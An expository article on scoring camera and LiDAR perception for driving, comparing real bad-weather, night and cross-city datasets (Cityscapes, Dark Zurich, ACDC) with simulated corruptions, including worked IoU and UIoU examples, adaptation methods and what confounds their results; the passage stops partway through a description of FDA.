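# Real driving datasets for bad weather, night and unfamiliar cities, compared with simulated corruptions

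## How driving perception is scored and what can change between training and use

A self-driving car, or a car that brakes and steers for its driver, must track where the road is, which objects are people or vehicles, and how far away they are. Its perception system is the software that works this out from sensor data. This software consists largely of neural networks trained on labelled recordings, most of which show clear days in a handful of cities. These networks make more mistakes in fog or snow, after dark, and in unfamiliar cities.

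Researchers use two methods to measure how many more errors perception systems make in unfamiliar conditions. Some drive a car full of sensors into bad weather or a new city, record the scene and have people label it. Others take a clear-weather recording and add fog, snow or blur with an algorithm, keeping the existing labels. This second method, simulated corruption, is much cheaper, but it is less clear whether it predicts real drops in performance. Judging that requires knowing what the scores count and what differs between two sets of images besides the weather.

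### Sensors and tasks

Perception systems draw on three main sensors. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which presents a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, describes what each does well. A camera records edges, colour and light, which help distinguish kinds of object, but distance is hard to work out from an image. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and returns 3D points that locate objects precisely, but the points are sparse and the range is typically 50 to 150 metres. Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures speed directly, but it returns even fewer points and locates objects less precisely. The three fail differently in difficult conditions, which is a good reason for a car to carry all of them.

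A network may use these data for semantic segmentation or detection. Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel of an image or every point of a LiDAR scan. A 2D detector draws a rectangle around each object in the image. A 3D detector places a box in space, with a position, length, width, height and heading. Researchers also score 3D boxes in bird's-eye view, where height doesn't affect the score.

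### Counting pixels

The obvious score for segmentation would be the share of pixels with the right label. Road, buildings and sky fill most of a street image, however, so a network could miss every pedestrian and still do well. The standard score is intersection over union (IoU), which Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, define for each class as

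IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where TP (true positives) counts the pixels that the network correctly gave to the class, FP (false positives) those it wrongly gave to the class, and FN (false negatives) those it missed.

For example, an image of 10,000 pixels might show only road and one pedestrian, who covers 400 pixels. If the network labels 500 pixels as person and gets 300 right, it has 200 false positives and 100 misses. The IoU for person is 300 / (300 + 200 + 100), or 50%. For road it is 9,400 / (9,400 + 100 + 200), or 96.9%. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the plain average over classes, here about 73.5%, although 97% of pixels have the right label.

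Within a class, large objects still affect the score most. One pedestrian close to the car can cover more pixels than a dozen at the end of the street, so the score can stay fairly high even when the model misses the distant ones. Cordts and colleagues proposed a second score that corrects for object size, but papers on bad weather mostly report plain mIoU.

The pixel counts are summed over the whole test set before the division, so the score for a mixed test set is not the average of the scores for its parts. Suppose that for the class bus, a network gets 900 of 1,000 relevant pixels (TP + FP + FN in the formula) right by day and 10 of 100 at night. The two IoUs are 90% and 10%, which average 50%. The pooled IoU is 910 out of 1,100, or 83%, because few of the relevant pixels come from night images.

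Pooling all the images, rather than averaging the scores for each condition, has a smaller effect on real scores, but one large enough to muddle a comparison. In *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), a dataset of Swiss roads, a network named HRNet scores 74.7% in fog, 65.3% at night, 77.7% in rain and 76.3% in snow. These scores average 73.5%, while the score on all the images together is 75.0%. Pooling does not always raise the score. In *A Study on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg, Werner and colleagues, 2024), one older network averages 50.6% over the same four conditions and scores 50.0% on the full set.

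### Counting boxes

A detector gives a confidence score to every box it proposes. If the user keeps only the most confident boxes, nearly all of them are right (high precision), but the detector misses many objects (low recall). Keeping more boxes finds more objects but also adds more false alarms. Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class, and mAP is the mean AP over classes.

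Detection scores depend on what counts as finding an object. In KITTI, an early and still popular dataset from around Karlsruhe, a predicted car box must overlap the true one with an IoU above 0.7, measured by volume in 3D or by area from above. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same rule. A box in exactly the right place can still fail it if the size is wrong. If a detector centres its box correctly on a 5-metre-long car but makes it 4 metres long and 10% too small in both width and height, the IoU from above is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the car counts as found. In 3D the IoU is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.65, so the same box counts as a false alarm and the car as missed. Even when Wang and colleagues trained and tested a LiDAR detector on the same dataset, nuScenes, its AP on nearby, unobstructed cars was 73.4% from above and 38.1% in 3D.

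Caesar and colleagues chose another rule for nuScenes. A predicted box matches if its centre is close enough to the true centre on the ground, and they average AP over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. They chose this rule partly because pedestrians and bicycles are so small from above that a slight error in position leaves no overlap between the predicted and true boxes. They also wanted to separate finding an object from estimating its size. In comparisons between countries, a detector that predicts the wrong length for cars can therefore lose most of its AP under the KITTI rule but fairly little under the nuScenes one.

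### Cityscapes and three reference points

Cityscapes is the usual training set for camera images. Cordts and colleagues recorded it from spring to autumn in 50 cities, mostly in Germany, and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow, which they thought needed their own techniques and datasets. Annotators labelled 5,000 of the images in fine detail, spending more than an hour and a half on each. When two of them labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels. The labels cover 30 classes, 19 of which are common enough to count in the score. The finely labelled images are split into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, and no city appears in more than one set.

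Light affects the score even within this fair-weather collection. Cordts and colleagues trained a network on the 500 validation images and tested it on subsets of the test set. City size and location changed the score by less than 1.5 points, but images from the end of the year scored 3.8 points above the test set as a whole, and images from cold days 4.5 points above. They attribute this to the softer light under cloud. A gap of three or four points between two real test sets may therefore have nothing to do with fog or snow.

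Studies of domain shift, the difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, usually report three kinds of model. The source-only model is trained on the original data and applied to the new data without adjustment. The oracle has the same architecture but is trained with labels from the new data. Adapted models fall between these two, and most use unsupervised domain adaptation, which uses images from the new conditions but no labels for them. Some methods restyle the training images to resemble the new ones; others train the network on its own predictions for the new images. Test-time adaptation, a more recent variant, adjusts the model while it is in use.

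Sakaridis and colleagues tested a segmentation network, DeepLabv2, which scored 65.1% mIoU on the Cityscapes validation images but 40.2% on their Swiss snow images. The oracle, trained on labelled snow images, reached 56.8%. FDA, the best adaptation method they tried, reached 46.9%, closing about 40% of the gap between the unadapted network and the oracle. Another method, AdaptSegNet, scored 35.3%, which is lower than the unadapted network.

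A model can outscore an oracle trained on only 400 images. HRNet scored 70.2% on snow after training on the snow images alone and 76.3% after training on images from the other three conditions as well. The gap between the source-only model and the oracle also depends on the network. Schwonberg and colleagues trained on images from a video game and tested on Cityscapes. With an older network, the source-only model scored 36.0% and the oracle 72.8%. With a newer one, pre-trained on a large collection of images and captions, the scores were 60.5% and 81.4%. The gap shrank from 37 points to 21 on the same data, so a loss measured on a network from 2017 is a poor guide to how badly a current one would do.

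### Five things that can change

The sensor may differ between training and use. KITTI's LiDAR has 64 beams and nuScenes' has 32, so a distant car returns fewer points in nuScenes. The light and air may differ, with darkness, fog, rain or falling snow. The scene may also look different because of its façades, road markings or vegetation, or because snow on the ground makes road and pavement the same white.

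How often each class occurs can also change between datasets, which is easy to overlook because no single image looks wrong. Cityscapes averages 7.0 people and 11.8 vehicles per image. KITTI, also recorded in Germany but on quieter suburban streets, averages 0.8 people and 4.1 vehicles. A network trained on one dataset will apply what it learned about how common people are to the other. Finally, the size and layout of objects vary from place to place. American cars are longer on average than German ones, and traffic in Singapore keeps to the left.

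*No More Discrimination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a study of how well segmentation carries over from city to city, uses a coarser division that separates only a city's overall appearance from its particular mix of scene components. The finer division is useful because the remedies have little in common. For example, correcting for car length does not help with fog.

Models in use can also encounter objects outside their training classes, but standard tests leave these objects out. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) tests models trained on Cityscapes on images from Hyderabad and Bangalore and, following common practice, scores only the 19 Cityscapes classes. Other objects don't count toward the score, however common they are on Indian streets.

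### A Cityscapes model in Swiss snow

It is tempting to read the fall from 65.1% to 40.2% as the effect of snow. Compare what changed there with what changes when an algorithm adds snow to Cityscapes images:

| | Real Swiss snow | Simulated snow on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | GoPro instead of an automotive stereo camera | unchanged |
| Light and air | winter light, falling snow | snow effect from an algorithm |
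| Look of the scene | snow on the ground, other streets | same streets |
| Class frequency | some highways and rural roads, other traffic | unchanged |
| Size and layout | probably similar | unchanged |

Sakaridis and colleagues argue that Switzerland is close enough to the Cityscapes cities to rule out geography, which lets researchers study the visual conditions in isolation. Schwonberg and colleagues disagree, arguing that place, weather and sensor all change between Cityscapes and ACDC. They are plainly right about the sensor, but the change in place is a matter of degree.

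ACDC also has clear-weather images of the same roads, so a model can be trained on those instead of Cityscapes and then tested on the adverse-condition images. Trained this way, DeepLabv2 scored 52.8% on snow, against 40.2% when trained on Cityscapes. The two scores come from different test images and different training runs, so the 12.6-point difference doesn't measure any single effect. Still, it suggests that much of the Cityscapes model's difficulty in Switzerland was caused by something other than snow.

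Even this cleaner comparison, which Schwonberg and colleagues call a pure shift, changes more than the weather. The traffic was different on the second drive, and the camera was in front of the windshield in normal conditions but behind it in snow, so only the snow images were taken through glass.

Simulated corruptions avoid these problems. Cityscapes-C, which *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (2025) uses alongside ACDC, adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to the original Cityscapes images. KITTI-C does something similar to LiDAR scans. *FIND* (Li, Hu and Duan, 2026) uses KITTI-C as a controlled comparison because the scene geometry stays fixed while sensor and weather effects vary. (It also calls these effects "real-world corruptions", although an algorithm produces them.) Every car, person and label is the same before and after, so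 any loss of accuracy must come from the added effect. Experimenters can also increase the severity to find the point where a model fails, which they can't do with real weather.

Such a test measures how much one algorithm's snow reduces a model's performance. It cannot show that real snow has the same effect, especially if the algorithm whitens the air but leaves the road bare. A real dataset shows how badly a model fails, and on which classes, in conditions that drivers meet, but it cannot by itself separate the effects of the weather, the camera and the streets. Researchers still use both. For example, *LiDSeg* (2026), which presents a segmentation method for bad weather, reports results on Cityscapes images with medium and dense simulated fog and on real images from ACDC.

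The labels differ too. If simulated fog completely hides a pedestrian, the label stays, and the network loses points for missing someone no human could find in that image either. People who label images of real fog or darkness, by contrast, must first decide what is there.

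## Dark Zurich: night images paired with daytime views

At night that decision is often impossible because parts of the image are too dark, noisy or blurred for anyone to tell what they show. Cityscapes leaves unreadable regions out of the score, so a network can label a black patch as road without penalty, even if there is a wall there. In other datasets, annotators guess what the regions show. BDD100K, a large driving dataset, includes 345 finely labelled night images. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2019), in *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, inspected them and found severe errors in about 70%, often sky labelled as building.

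Their own dataset, Dark Zurich, gives the annotator a daytime photo of the same place.

### The recordings

The researchers, who later made ACDC, drove several laps in separate parts of Zurich with a GoPro at the windshield. They repeated each lap in daylight, at twilight and at night on the same day. They then used GPS to match every dark image to the daytime image taken nearest the same spot. Each pair, called a correspondence, shows roughly the same view with different cars and people.

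The training laps supply 3,041 daytime, 2,920 twilight and 2,416 night images, all unlabelled. For the labelled images, the researchers set aside other laps and took a frame every 50 metres or 20 seconds, whichever came first. The 2019 paper has 151 labelled night images, all from one test lap. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2020) added 50 validation images from another lap, for a total of 201. This is a small set, but WildDash, the only earlier dataset with fine and reliable night labels, had 13. The test labels are not public, so researchers submit their predictions to a server for scoring.

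### Labelling in two steps

The annotator starts with the night image alone. She marks every region where she is certain which of the 19 Cityscapes classes applies, or that none does. Everything else goes into the invalid mask, a map of the pixels she could not identify from that image.

She then opens the daytime photo and labels the night image, including dark regions that the photo makes clear. If the photo shows a building where the night image is black, she labels those pixels as building. They also stay in the invalid mask, which marks pixels she could not identify from the night image alone. The two views never line up exactly, so she draws these regions cautiously and may leave unlabelled strips along their edges. Anything still unclear gets no label and does not count toward the score.

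The daytime photo only helps annotators identify things that stay in place. It doesn't show a pedestrian who was in deep shadow that night, so the annotator has no way to find that person. This limitation is awkward because both papers use a missed pedestrian to explain why a car should know which parts of an image are unreadable.

To check the labels, two people annotated the same 20 images. They agreed on 95% of the invalid mask and 93.5% of the labelled pixels, not far below the 96% for Cityscapes' daytime images.

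In the test images, 56.7 million of the 272.2 million labelled pixels (21%) are invalid. Across all 201 images, 90.2 million of 366.8 million are invalid. Subtracting the test counts from these totals gives 35% for the validation images, so the validation lap is much harder to read than the test lap.

### Giving credit for a withheld prediction

Ordinary mIoU on Dark Zurich counts every labelled pixel, including those marked invalid, so a network loses points for mistakes in areas where no person could tell what is there. The same happens when simulated fog completely hides an object. Sakaridis and colleagues proposed a second score, uncertainty-aware IoU (UIoU), that lets the network label a pixel "invalid" instead of assigning it a class.

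The network needs no extra training for this. At each pixel it already gives a probability for each of the 19 classes, and the highest of these is its confidence. The tester picks a threshold θ, and any pixel with lower confidence becomes "invalid". In the score for a class, TP, FP and FN mean what they do in ordinary IoU, except that a withheld pixel counts toward none of them. Two counts are new:

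- TI (true invalids): pixels of the class that the network withholds and that are in the invalid mask
- FI (false invalids): pixels of the class that it withholds although the annotator could read them

UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

In UIoU, leaving an unreadable pixel unlabelled counts the same as labelling it correctly, and leaving a readable pixel unlabelled counts the same as labelling it wrongly. At the lowest threshold, 1/19, the network labels every pixel, so UIoU equals IoU.

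Suppose 1,000 pixels show a building, 700 of them readable and 300 invalid. The network correctly labels 600 of the readable pixels and 100 of the invalid ones. It also labels 100 pixels of black sky, all in the invalid mask, as building. If the network withholds no labels, there are 700 true positives, 300 false negatives and 100 false positives, so the IoU is 700 / 1,100, or 63.6%.

At a higher threshold, the network withholds all the invalid pixels, along with 50 readable building pixels that it had labeled correctly. TP falls to 550 and FN falls to 100, while TI is 300 and FI is 50. The false positives disappear because the network no longer labels the black sky as building. UIoU is (550 + 300) / (550 + 300 + 0 + 100 + 50), or 85%. Withholding every pixel would score only 30%, since TI would be 300 and FI would be 700.

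The 2019 paper proves that withholding must raise the score if the network is less confident on every invalid pixel than on every readable one and makes at least one mistake on the invalid ones. A threshold between the two groups then withholds only invalid pixels. Those the network labeled correctly move from TP to TI, which leaves the score unchanged, while each withheld mistake either adds to the numerator or removes a false positive.

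Real networks do not separate the two groups so cleanly, but they do so well enough to gain. For the four models that Sakaridis and colleagues tested in 2020, the best UIoU was 2 to 3 points above the ordinary score. The choice of threshold can change the order, however. Their newer method, MGCDA, was slightly ahead of the older one, GCMA, at low thresholds and clearly behind at high ones, because it was less confident on readable pixels. (ACDC averages the score over thresholds instead.)

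### From day to night by way of twilight

Both methods adapt a network to night without night labels. They start from RefineNet, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, and rely on the idea that a model makes fewer mistakes in twilight than in full darkness, so it can learn from twilight first. GCMA, short for guided curriculum model adaptation, works as follows:

1. The daytime network labels the unlabelled daytime images of Zurich. Such machine-made labels are called pseudo-labels.
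2. CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one style to another, makes the Cityscapes images look like twilight. Their human labels still apply. Training on these images and on the daytime images from step 1 produces a twilight network.
3. The twilight network labels the real twilight images, and the matching daytime views help correct the result.
4. CycleGAN makes the Cityscapes images look like night. Training on these and on the corrected twilight images produces the night network.

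The segmentation network never trains on a real night image. Those images only serve to teach CycleGAN what night looks like.

The correction in step 3 first has to align the two views. GCMA does this by smoothing the daytime predictions along the colour edges of the dark image, which can erase signs and poles when the views are badly misaligned. MGCDA (map-guided curriculum domain adaptation) instead estimates the depth of the daytime scene and the camera's movement between the two photos, then uses both to shift each prediction. MGCDA fell back on GCMA's smoothing for the 1,852 of 2,920 pairs that had too few matching points to estimate the movement.

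The method then blends the two predictions at each pixel. The daytime one has the weight

αF₁ / (F₂ + αF₁)

where F₁ is the confidence of the daytime prediction and F₂ that of the twilight one. The factor α is normally 0.6, which favours the twilight image when both are equally confident. It drops to 0.3 when one prediction is something movable, such as a car, and the other image gives that class a probability of 0.2 or less. With confidences of 0.9 by day and 0.4 at twilight, the daytime prediction normally has 57% of the weight, but only 40% if it shows a car for which the twilight image gives little evidence.

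The same correction can work directly on night images while the car is driving, if the car carries a map of daytime photos. Using it this way raised MGCDA's score on the test images from 42.5% to 44.1%.

### How much the curriculum adds

Without adaptation, RefineNet scores 28.5% mIoU on the Dark Zurich test set, compared with 65.2% on the Cityscapes validation images. GCMA raises the Dark Zurich score to 42.0% and MGCDA to 42.5%. Three general adaptation methods of the time, which do not use twilight images or matched views, reach 30% to 31%.

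The order of training matters. Sakaridis and colleagues got a score of 34.0% when they mixed all the data into a single stage, and 38.2% when they trained on twilight images before night ones. With the daytime correction, the score was 40.3% using GCMA's alignment and 42.5% using the new alignment.

Another result makes the real images look less important. RefineNet scored 40.2% when trained in one step on only Cityscapes images restyled as night. By that measure, simulated night accounts for nearly 12 of the 14 points that MGCDA gained. Real images with uncorrected labels may even have hurt, since the curriculum without the daytime correction scored 2 points lower than the restyled images alone.

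Brightening the night images before giving them to the daytime network lowered its score. Three standard enhancement methods reduced it from 28.5% to between 17.9% and 23.0%, and turning night into day with CycleGAN reduced it to 7.2%. The processed images may look clearer to a person, but they don't resemble the daytime photos that the network trained on.

### The classes that fail

The unadapted RefineNet has a low average, but its scores vary widely by class. It reaches 68.8% on road and 63.6% on car, but only 9.3% on bicycle, 6.8% on truck, 0.3% on sky and 0.2% on bus. Sky is among the easiest classes by day, but at night it is black, and BDD100K's annotators also mistook it for building.

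MGCDA brings sky to 55.8% and truck to 66.0%, but wall falls from 20.8% to 7.8% and bus stays at zero. *DANNet* (2021) drops twilight images and trains on pairs of night and daytime images, using the network's daytime predictions as labels for things that don't move. With RefineNet, it reaches 84.0% on sky and 0.3% on bus. Its best version uses another network and averages 45.2%. *Cross-Domain Correlation Distillation for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Nighttime Semantic Segmentation* (2022) uses the same 2,416 pairs and averages 47.5%, with bus at 0.1%.

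### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods score much higher, and several of the best don't need the daytime views. *DUDA* (2025), which trains a small network with the help of a larger one, uses the Cityscapes labels and the unlabelled night images. It scores 60.3% on the test set, compared with 60.2% for an earlier method, MIC.

Much of this progress comes from better networks. *DUDA* reports that MIC scores 49.4% with an older convolutional network and 60.2% with a transformer, a newer design. With the older network, it scores 0.0% on sky despite training on thousands of night images. MIC trains a network on the network's own predictions, so a consistent mistake about the sky can probably reinforce itself.

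Some classes have hardly improved. The best DUDA model scores 13.1% on bus and 25.6% on fence. It scores 35.7% on traffic lights, below the 40.5% that GCMA reached in 2019.

Two papers report results on the 50 validation images instead. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) presents HeuSCM, which learns which classes to train on at each stage, and scores 52.8%. *Ultra* (2026) also adapts from Cityscapes to Dark Zurich and reports the same score.

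| Model | Training data | Test mIoU (151 images) | Validation mIoU (50 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | Cityscapes | 28.5% | 15.2% |
| GCMA | Cityscapes, also restyled; Zurich day and twilight images | 42.0% | 26.7% |
| MGCDA | as GCMA | 42.5% | 26.1% |
| HRDA | Cityscapes; unlabelled Dark Zurich images | 55.9% | 42.1% |
| MIC | as HRDA | 60.2% | – |
| *DUDA* | as HRDA | 60.3% | – |
| HeuSCM | as HRDA | – | 52.8% |
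| *Ultra* | as HRDA | – | 52.8% |

Scores can't be compared across the two columns. Every model with both scores does 13 to 16 points worse on the validation images, which is consistent with their larger share of unreadable pixels. HeuSCM's validation score of 52.8% could therefore be a better result than DUDA's 60.3%.

### One city and a few kilometres of road

GCMA and MGCDA rank in opposite order in the two columns, which shows that a gap of half a point means little here. The images are at most 50 metres apart, so the test set covers at most about 7.5 km of road and the validation set at most 2.5 km. Neighbouring images also resemble each other, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated images would.

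Rare classes make this worse, because each of the 19 classes has the same weight in the mean. DUDA and MIC are 0.1 points apart on average, but DUDA is 17.6 points higher on truck and 10.2 lower on motorcycle. The truck difference alone changes mIoU by 0.9 points. HeuSCM leads the previous best method by 0.3 points on the 50 validation images, and a 6-point change in a single class would erase that lead. One or two vehicles could plausibly cause that change. The jump from 28.5% to 42% is far too large to explain that way.

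A method that clearly leads on Dark Zurich may not lead in other cities. Sakaridis and colleagues selected 87 night images from BDD100K whose labels had no obvious errors. MGCDA scores 34.9% on these images, ahead of the 2022 method at 33.0% and DANNet with RefineNet at 30.3%, although both beat it on Dark Zurich. Both later methods trained on real night images of Zurich, so they may have learned how that city's street lighting looks through that camera.

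The camera and the city changed along with the lighting, so the fall from 65.2% to 28.5% can't be attributed to darkness alone. Dark Zurich has daytime views of the same streets but no labels for them, so researchers can't use it to measure how well the same network performs there by day.

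## ACDC: fog, night, rain and snow on the same Swiss roads

ACDC, by the same researchers, covers fog, rain and snow as well as night. It has 4,006 finely labelled images taken in bad conditions, compared with Dark Zurich's 201, and each comes with a clear daytime view of the same place. In the 2021 release, those clear views had no labels, just as in Dark Zurich. The researchers later labelled some of them, so users can now test a network in good and bad weather with the same camera in the same region.

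### One condition per drive

Sakaridis and colleagues filmed for several days, mostly in towns but also on highways and in the countryside. Each drive had only one difficulty, so the fog drives, for example, took place by day without rain or snow. They discarded stretches where the condition was mild, so ACDC scores are of little use for judging performance in light haze or drizzle. For snow, they accepted either falling snow or snow on the ground.

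They repeated every route in clear daylight and matched the two drives by GPS. Picking the nearest daytime image, as for Dark Zurich, can go wrong when a route loops back on itself, because that image may come from another pass through the same junction, with the camera pointing a different way. For ACDC, the researchers matched each drive as a whole. If d(i, j) is the distance between point i of the bad-weather drive and point j of the clear one, their algorithm fills in a table of costs:

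C(i, j) = d(i, j) + the smallest C(i − 1, k) with k ≤ j

Each entry is the smallest total distance for the first i points if point i is paired with point j. The condition k ≤ j stops the pairs from running backwards along the clear drive, so the algorithm can't jump back to an earlier pass through the junction. The algorithm then takes the smallest entry for the last point and traces back the pairs that led to it.

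The researchers picked 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow and 1,006 of night, looking for complex and varied scenes. Each condition has 400 training images, 100 validation images (106 for night) and 500 test images. The training, validation and test sets share no locations, even across conditions, so a street in the fog training images does not appear in the snow test images. This prevents a network from scoring well by memorizing particular buildings, though training on other Swiss streets filmed with the same GoPro can still help it.

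### 3.3 hours per image

Professional annotators spent an average of 3.3 hours on each image, about twice as long as for Cityscapes. As for Dark Zurich, they worked in two steps, first from the image alone and then with the clear view. In the second step they also had the video the image came from, which helps with moving objects that a daytime photo can't show. For example, a pedestrian lost in shadow in one frame may walk under a street lamp a second later, and the annotator can go back and label her.

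Annotators had up to 20 minutes per image for the second step, and Sakaridis and colleagues asked them to start with road users and distant or unclear objects. In the end they labelled 92.5% of all pixels, 84.9% from the image alone and 7.5% with the extra material, and left the rest blank. About 8% of the labelled pixels are therefore invalid, meaning unreadable from the image alone, compared with 21% in Dark Zurich's test images. Most of ACDC was filmed by day, which probably explains much of the difference.

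### BDD100K's label errors

Sakaridis and colleagues checked by hand all 10,000 BDD100K images that have pixel labels and found 1,346 taken in bad conditions: 765 in snow, 345 at night, 213 in rain and only 23 in fog. Before ACDC, BDD100K had seemed the obvious dataset for testing segmentation in such conditions.

BDD100K's annotators labelled these images in the same way as the clear ones, with no second view to check against. This causes labelling errors, so a method that improves the recognition of dark skies could lower a network's score. If an annotator has labelled a black sky as building, a network that correctly predicts "sky" gets false positives for sky and misses for building, while a network that wrongly predicts "building" is scored as correct.

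The ACDC paper marks BDD100K's labels as unreliable in general, but the evidence it cites is the inspection for Dark Zurich, which covered only the night images. That inspection did not measure how common errors are in the 765 snow images, where the scene is usually much easier to read.

The paper also describes ACDC as ten times larger than any competing dataset for fog, night and rain. This is true for fog, where the next largest set had 101 images. For night and rain, ACDC is about three times the size of the largest earlier sets, which are BDD100K's night set and a rain set with labels for only three classes.

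### Networks trained on Cityscapes

HRNet, one of the strongest segmentation networks of 2021, scored 80.4% on Cityscapes but only 35.3% on ACDC when trained on Cityscapes. After training on ACDC's 1,600 labelled images, it scored 75.0% on ACDC. Newer networks lose far less accuracy on ACDC, but these figures shaped how researchers thought about the problem for years.

A good Cityscapes score did not predict which network would handle Swiss weather well. Of the four networks that Sakaridis and colleagues trained separately on Cityscapes and ACDC, HRNet did worst on ACDC after training on Cityscapes and best after training on ACDC. RefineNet, an older design, scored 43.7% on ACDC after training on Cityscapes, 8 points ahead of HRNet, and 65.3% after training on ACDC, 10 points behind it.

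The researchers suspected that HRNet was powerful enough to overfit to Cityscapes by learning details peculiar to it. When they trained it on both datasets together, it scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, so one network can evidently learn both without losing accuracy on either. This fits the overfitting explanation but does not show which details HRNet had relied on.

### Training on one condition and testing on another

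The next experiment used DeepLabv3+, a successor to DeepLabv2. The researchers trained a separate copy on the 400 images of each condition and tested every copy on all four:

| Trained on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 45.7% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% |
| ACDC fog | 68.7% | 40.7% | 63.5% | 59.1% |
| ACDC night | 58.5% | 59.2% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| ACDC rain | 65.2% | 46.0% | 73.5% | 63.5% |
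| ACDC snow | 59.2% | 38.0% | 69.3% | 70.5% |

Training on the matching condition adds 23 points in fog, 34 at night, 23.5 in rain and 28.5 in snow. Night is the hardest condition both before and after this training.

The night-trained network scores 50% to 59% on the other conditions, well above the 38% to 46% that the other networks score at night. Sakaridis and colleagues infer that what a network learns at night carries over better to other conditions than the reverse. But the night test images are harder for every network, including the one trained on night, and that alone could produce the gap.

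Comparing networks on the same test images avoids this problem. In fog, rain and snow, the night-trained network does worse than the other two networks trained on the wrong condition. In snow, for example, it scores 49.6%, while the fog-trained network scores 59.1% and the rain-trained one 63.5%. By this measure, training on night images transfers worst and training on rain images transfers best, averaging 58% on the other three conditions. The losses relative to a network trained on the condition being tested are nearly symmetrical. The night-trained network loses 16 points on average in fog, rain and snow, and the others lose 18 at night.

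Every ACDC-trained network beats the Cityscapes-trained one on every condition, including those it wasn't trained on. Training on 400 foggy daytime images raises the night score from 25.0% to 40.7%. Those images contain no darkness, so most of the gain probably comes from something else that ACDC's images share, such as the camera or the look of Swiss roads. Some may also come from learning to cope with low contrast, which fog and darkness have in common.

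Training on all four conditions together usually helped a little more than training on each one alone. DeepLabv3+ gained up to 1.7 points on three conditions and lost 0.9 on snow, while HRNet gained 2 to 6 points on all four. But the combined training set is four times as large, so the gain may come from having more images rather than more varied conditions.

### Which classes fail, and when

The networks trained and tested on a single condition show what remains difficult after training. These are DeepLabv3+'s IoUs for some of the 19 classes:

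| Class | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 93.8% | 94.7% | 92.8% | 91.9% |
| Sidewalk | 77.4% | 75.9% | 77.4% | 70.9% |
| Building | 88.8% | 85.0% | 93.9% | 90.1% |
| Vegetation | 87.7% | 76.1% | 94.2% | 92.0% |
| Sky | 98.2% | 84.2% | 98.6% | 97.6% |
| Traffic sign | 71.7% | 54.4% | 75.9% | 74.5% |
| Person | 53.5% | 67.4% | 70.8% | 78.2% |
| Bicycle | 40.1% | 49.8% | 66.1% | 69.4% |
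| Truck | 69.3% | 8.3% | 67.7% | 61.7% |

Road and sidewalk score lowest in snow, which hides the kerb and makes them the same colour. Fog lowers scores most for small objects. A distant cyclist covers few pixels, and fog removes most of the cyclist's contrast with the background. Night lowers scores most for things that give off no light and that headlights rarely reach, such as trees, façades and the sky.

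These explanations fit the networks trained on ACDC better than the Cityscapes-trained ones. Before training on ACDC, DeepLabv3+ scored 32.6% on sidewalk in snow and 29.8% in rain, where no snow covers the kerb. HRNet scored 9.3% in snow and 6.7% in rain. Snow was therefore not the main reason these networks missed Swiss sidewalks. Wet surfaces and the change of camera and streets may have contributed.

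Other early failures are more closely tied to the condition. The Cityscapes-trained DeepLabv3+ scored 6.6% on sky at night, and HRNet scored 0.1%. In snow, all five Cityscapes-trained networks scored 4.1% or less on terrain, the class for grass and soil, presumably because their training images showed it only as green or brown. Training on snow images raised DeepLabv3+'s terrain score to 47.0%.

The truck score at night is only 8.3%, possibly because the 400 night training images contain too few trucks to learn from. HRDA, a later method adapted from Cityscapes to Dark Zurich, scores 63.5% on the same class and the same test images without using any labelled night images. Cityscapes has plenty of trucks.

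### Why most adaptation methods of 2021 did not help

Labelling bad-weather images is expensive, so the researchers also tested eight methods that adapt a Cityscapes model with unlabelled ACDC images. All used DeepLabv2, which scored 55.3% on ACDC when trained on all the ACDC labels and 38.0% without adaptation. Six of the eight methods lowered that unadapted score, to between 32.7% and 37.7%, and CLAN raised it by one point. Only FDA improved it substantially, to 45.7%, still below the 47.1% that DeepLabv2 reached after training on 100 labelled ACDC images.

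The methods had worked well on the usual test of the time, adapting from video-game images to Cityscapes. Sakaridis and colleagues used the settings tuned for that test, and different settings might have narrowed the gap. FDA had an advantage because its standard procedure averages the predictions of three separately trained networks.

A deeper reason for the failures lies in the adversarial training that several of the methods use. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to classify whether a set of internal features came from a Cityscapes image or an ACDC one, and the segmentation network is trained to produce features that the discriminator misclassifies. *Condition-Invariant Semantic Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2023) points out that the two images show different scenes. The discriminator can therefore tell them apart by their content as well as by the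 weather, so the training also pushes the segmentation network to hide real differences between the scenes.

The drop in accuracy is clearest for sky. On snow images, the unadapted network scored 49.9% on this class, but after adaptation to snow, six of the seven methods tested scored between 0.1% and 11.2%. The loss on sky accounts for about half of AdaptSegNet's drop in mIoU.

FDA has no discriminator. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which sets its strength, and a phase, which sets its position. The longest waves carry broad patterns of brightness and colour, while the phases largely determine where the edges are. FDA does the following:

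1. It takes a labelled Cityscapes image and an unlabelled ACDC image.
2. It replaces the amplitudes of the longest waves in the first image with those from the second.
3. It keeps all the phases and the remaining amplitudes, and converts the result back into an image.
4. It trains the network on this image with the original Cityscapes labels.

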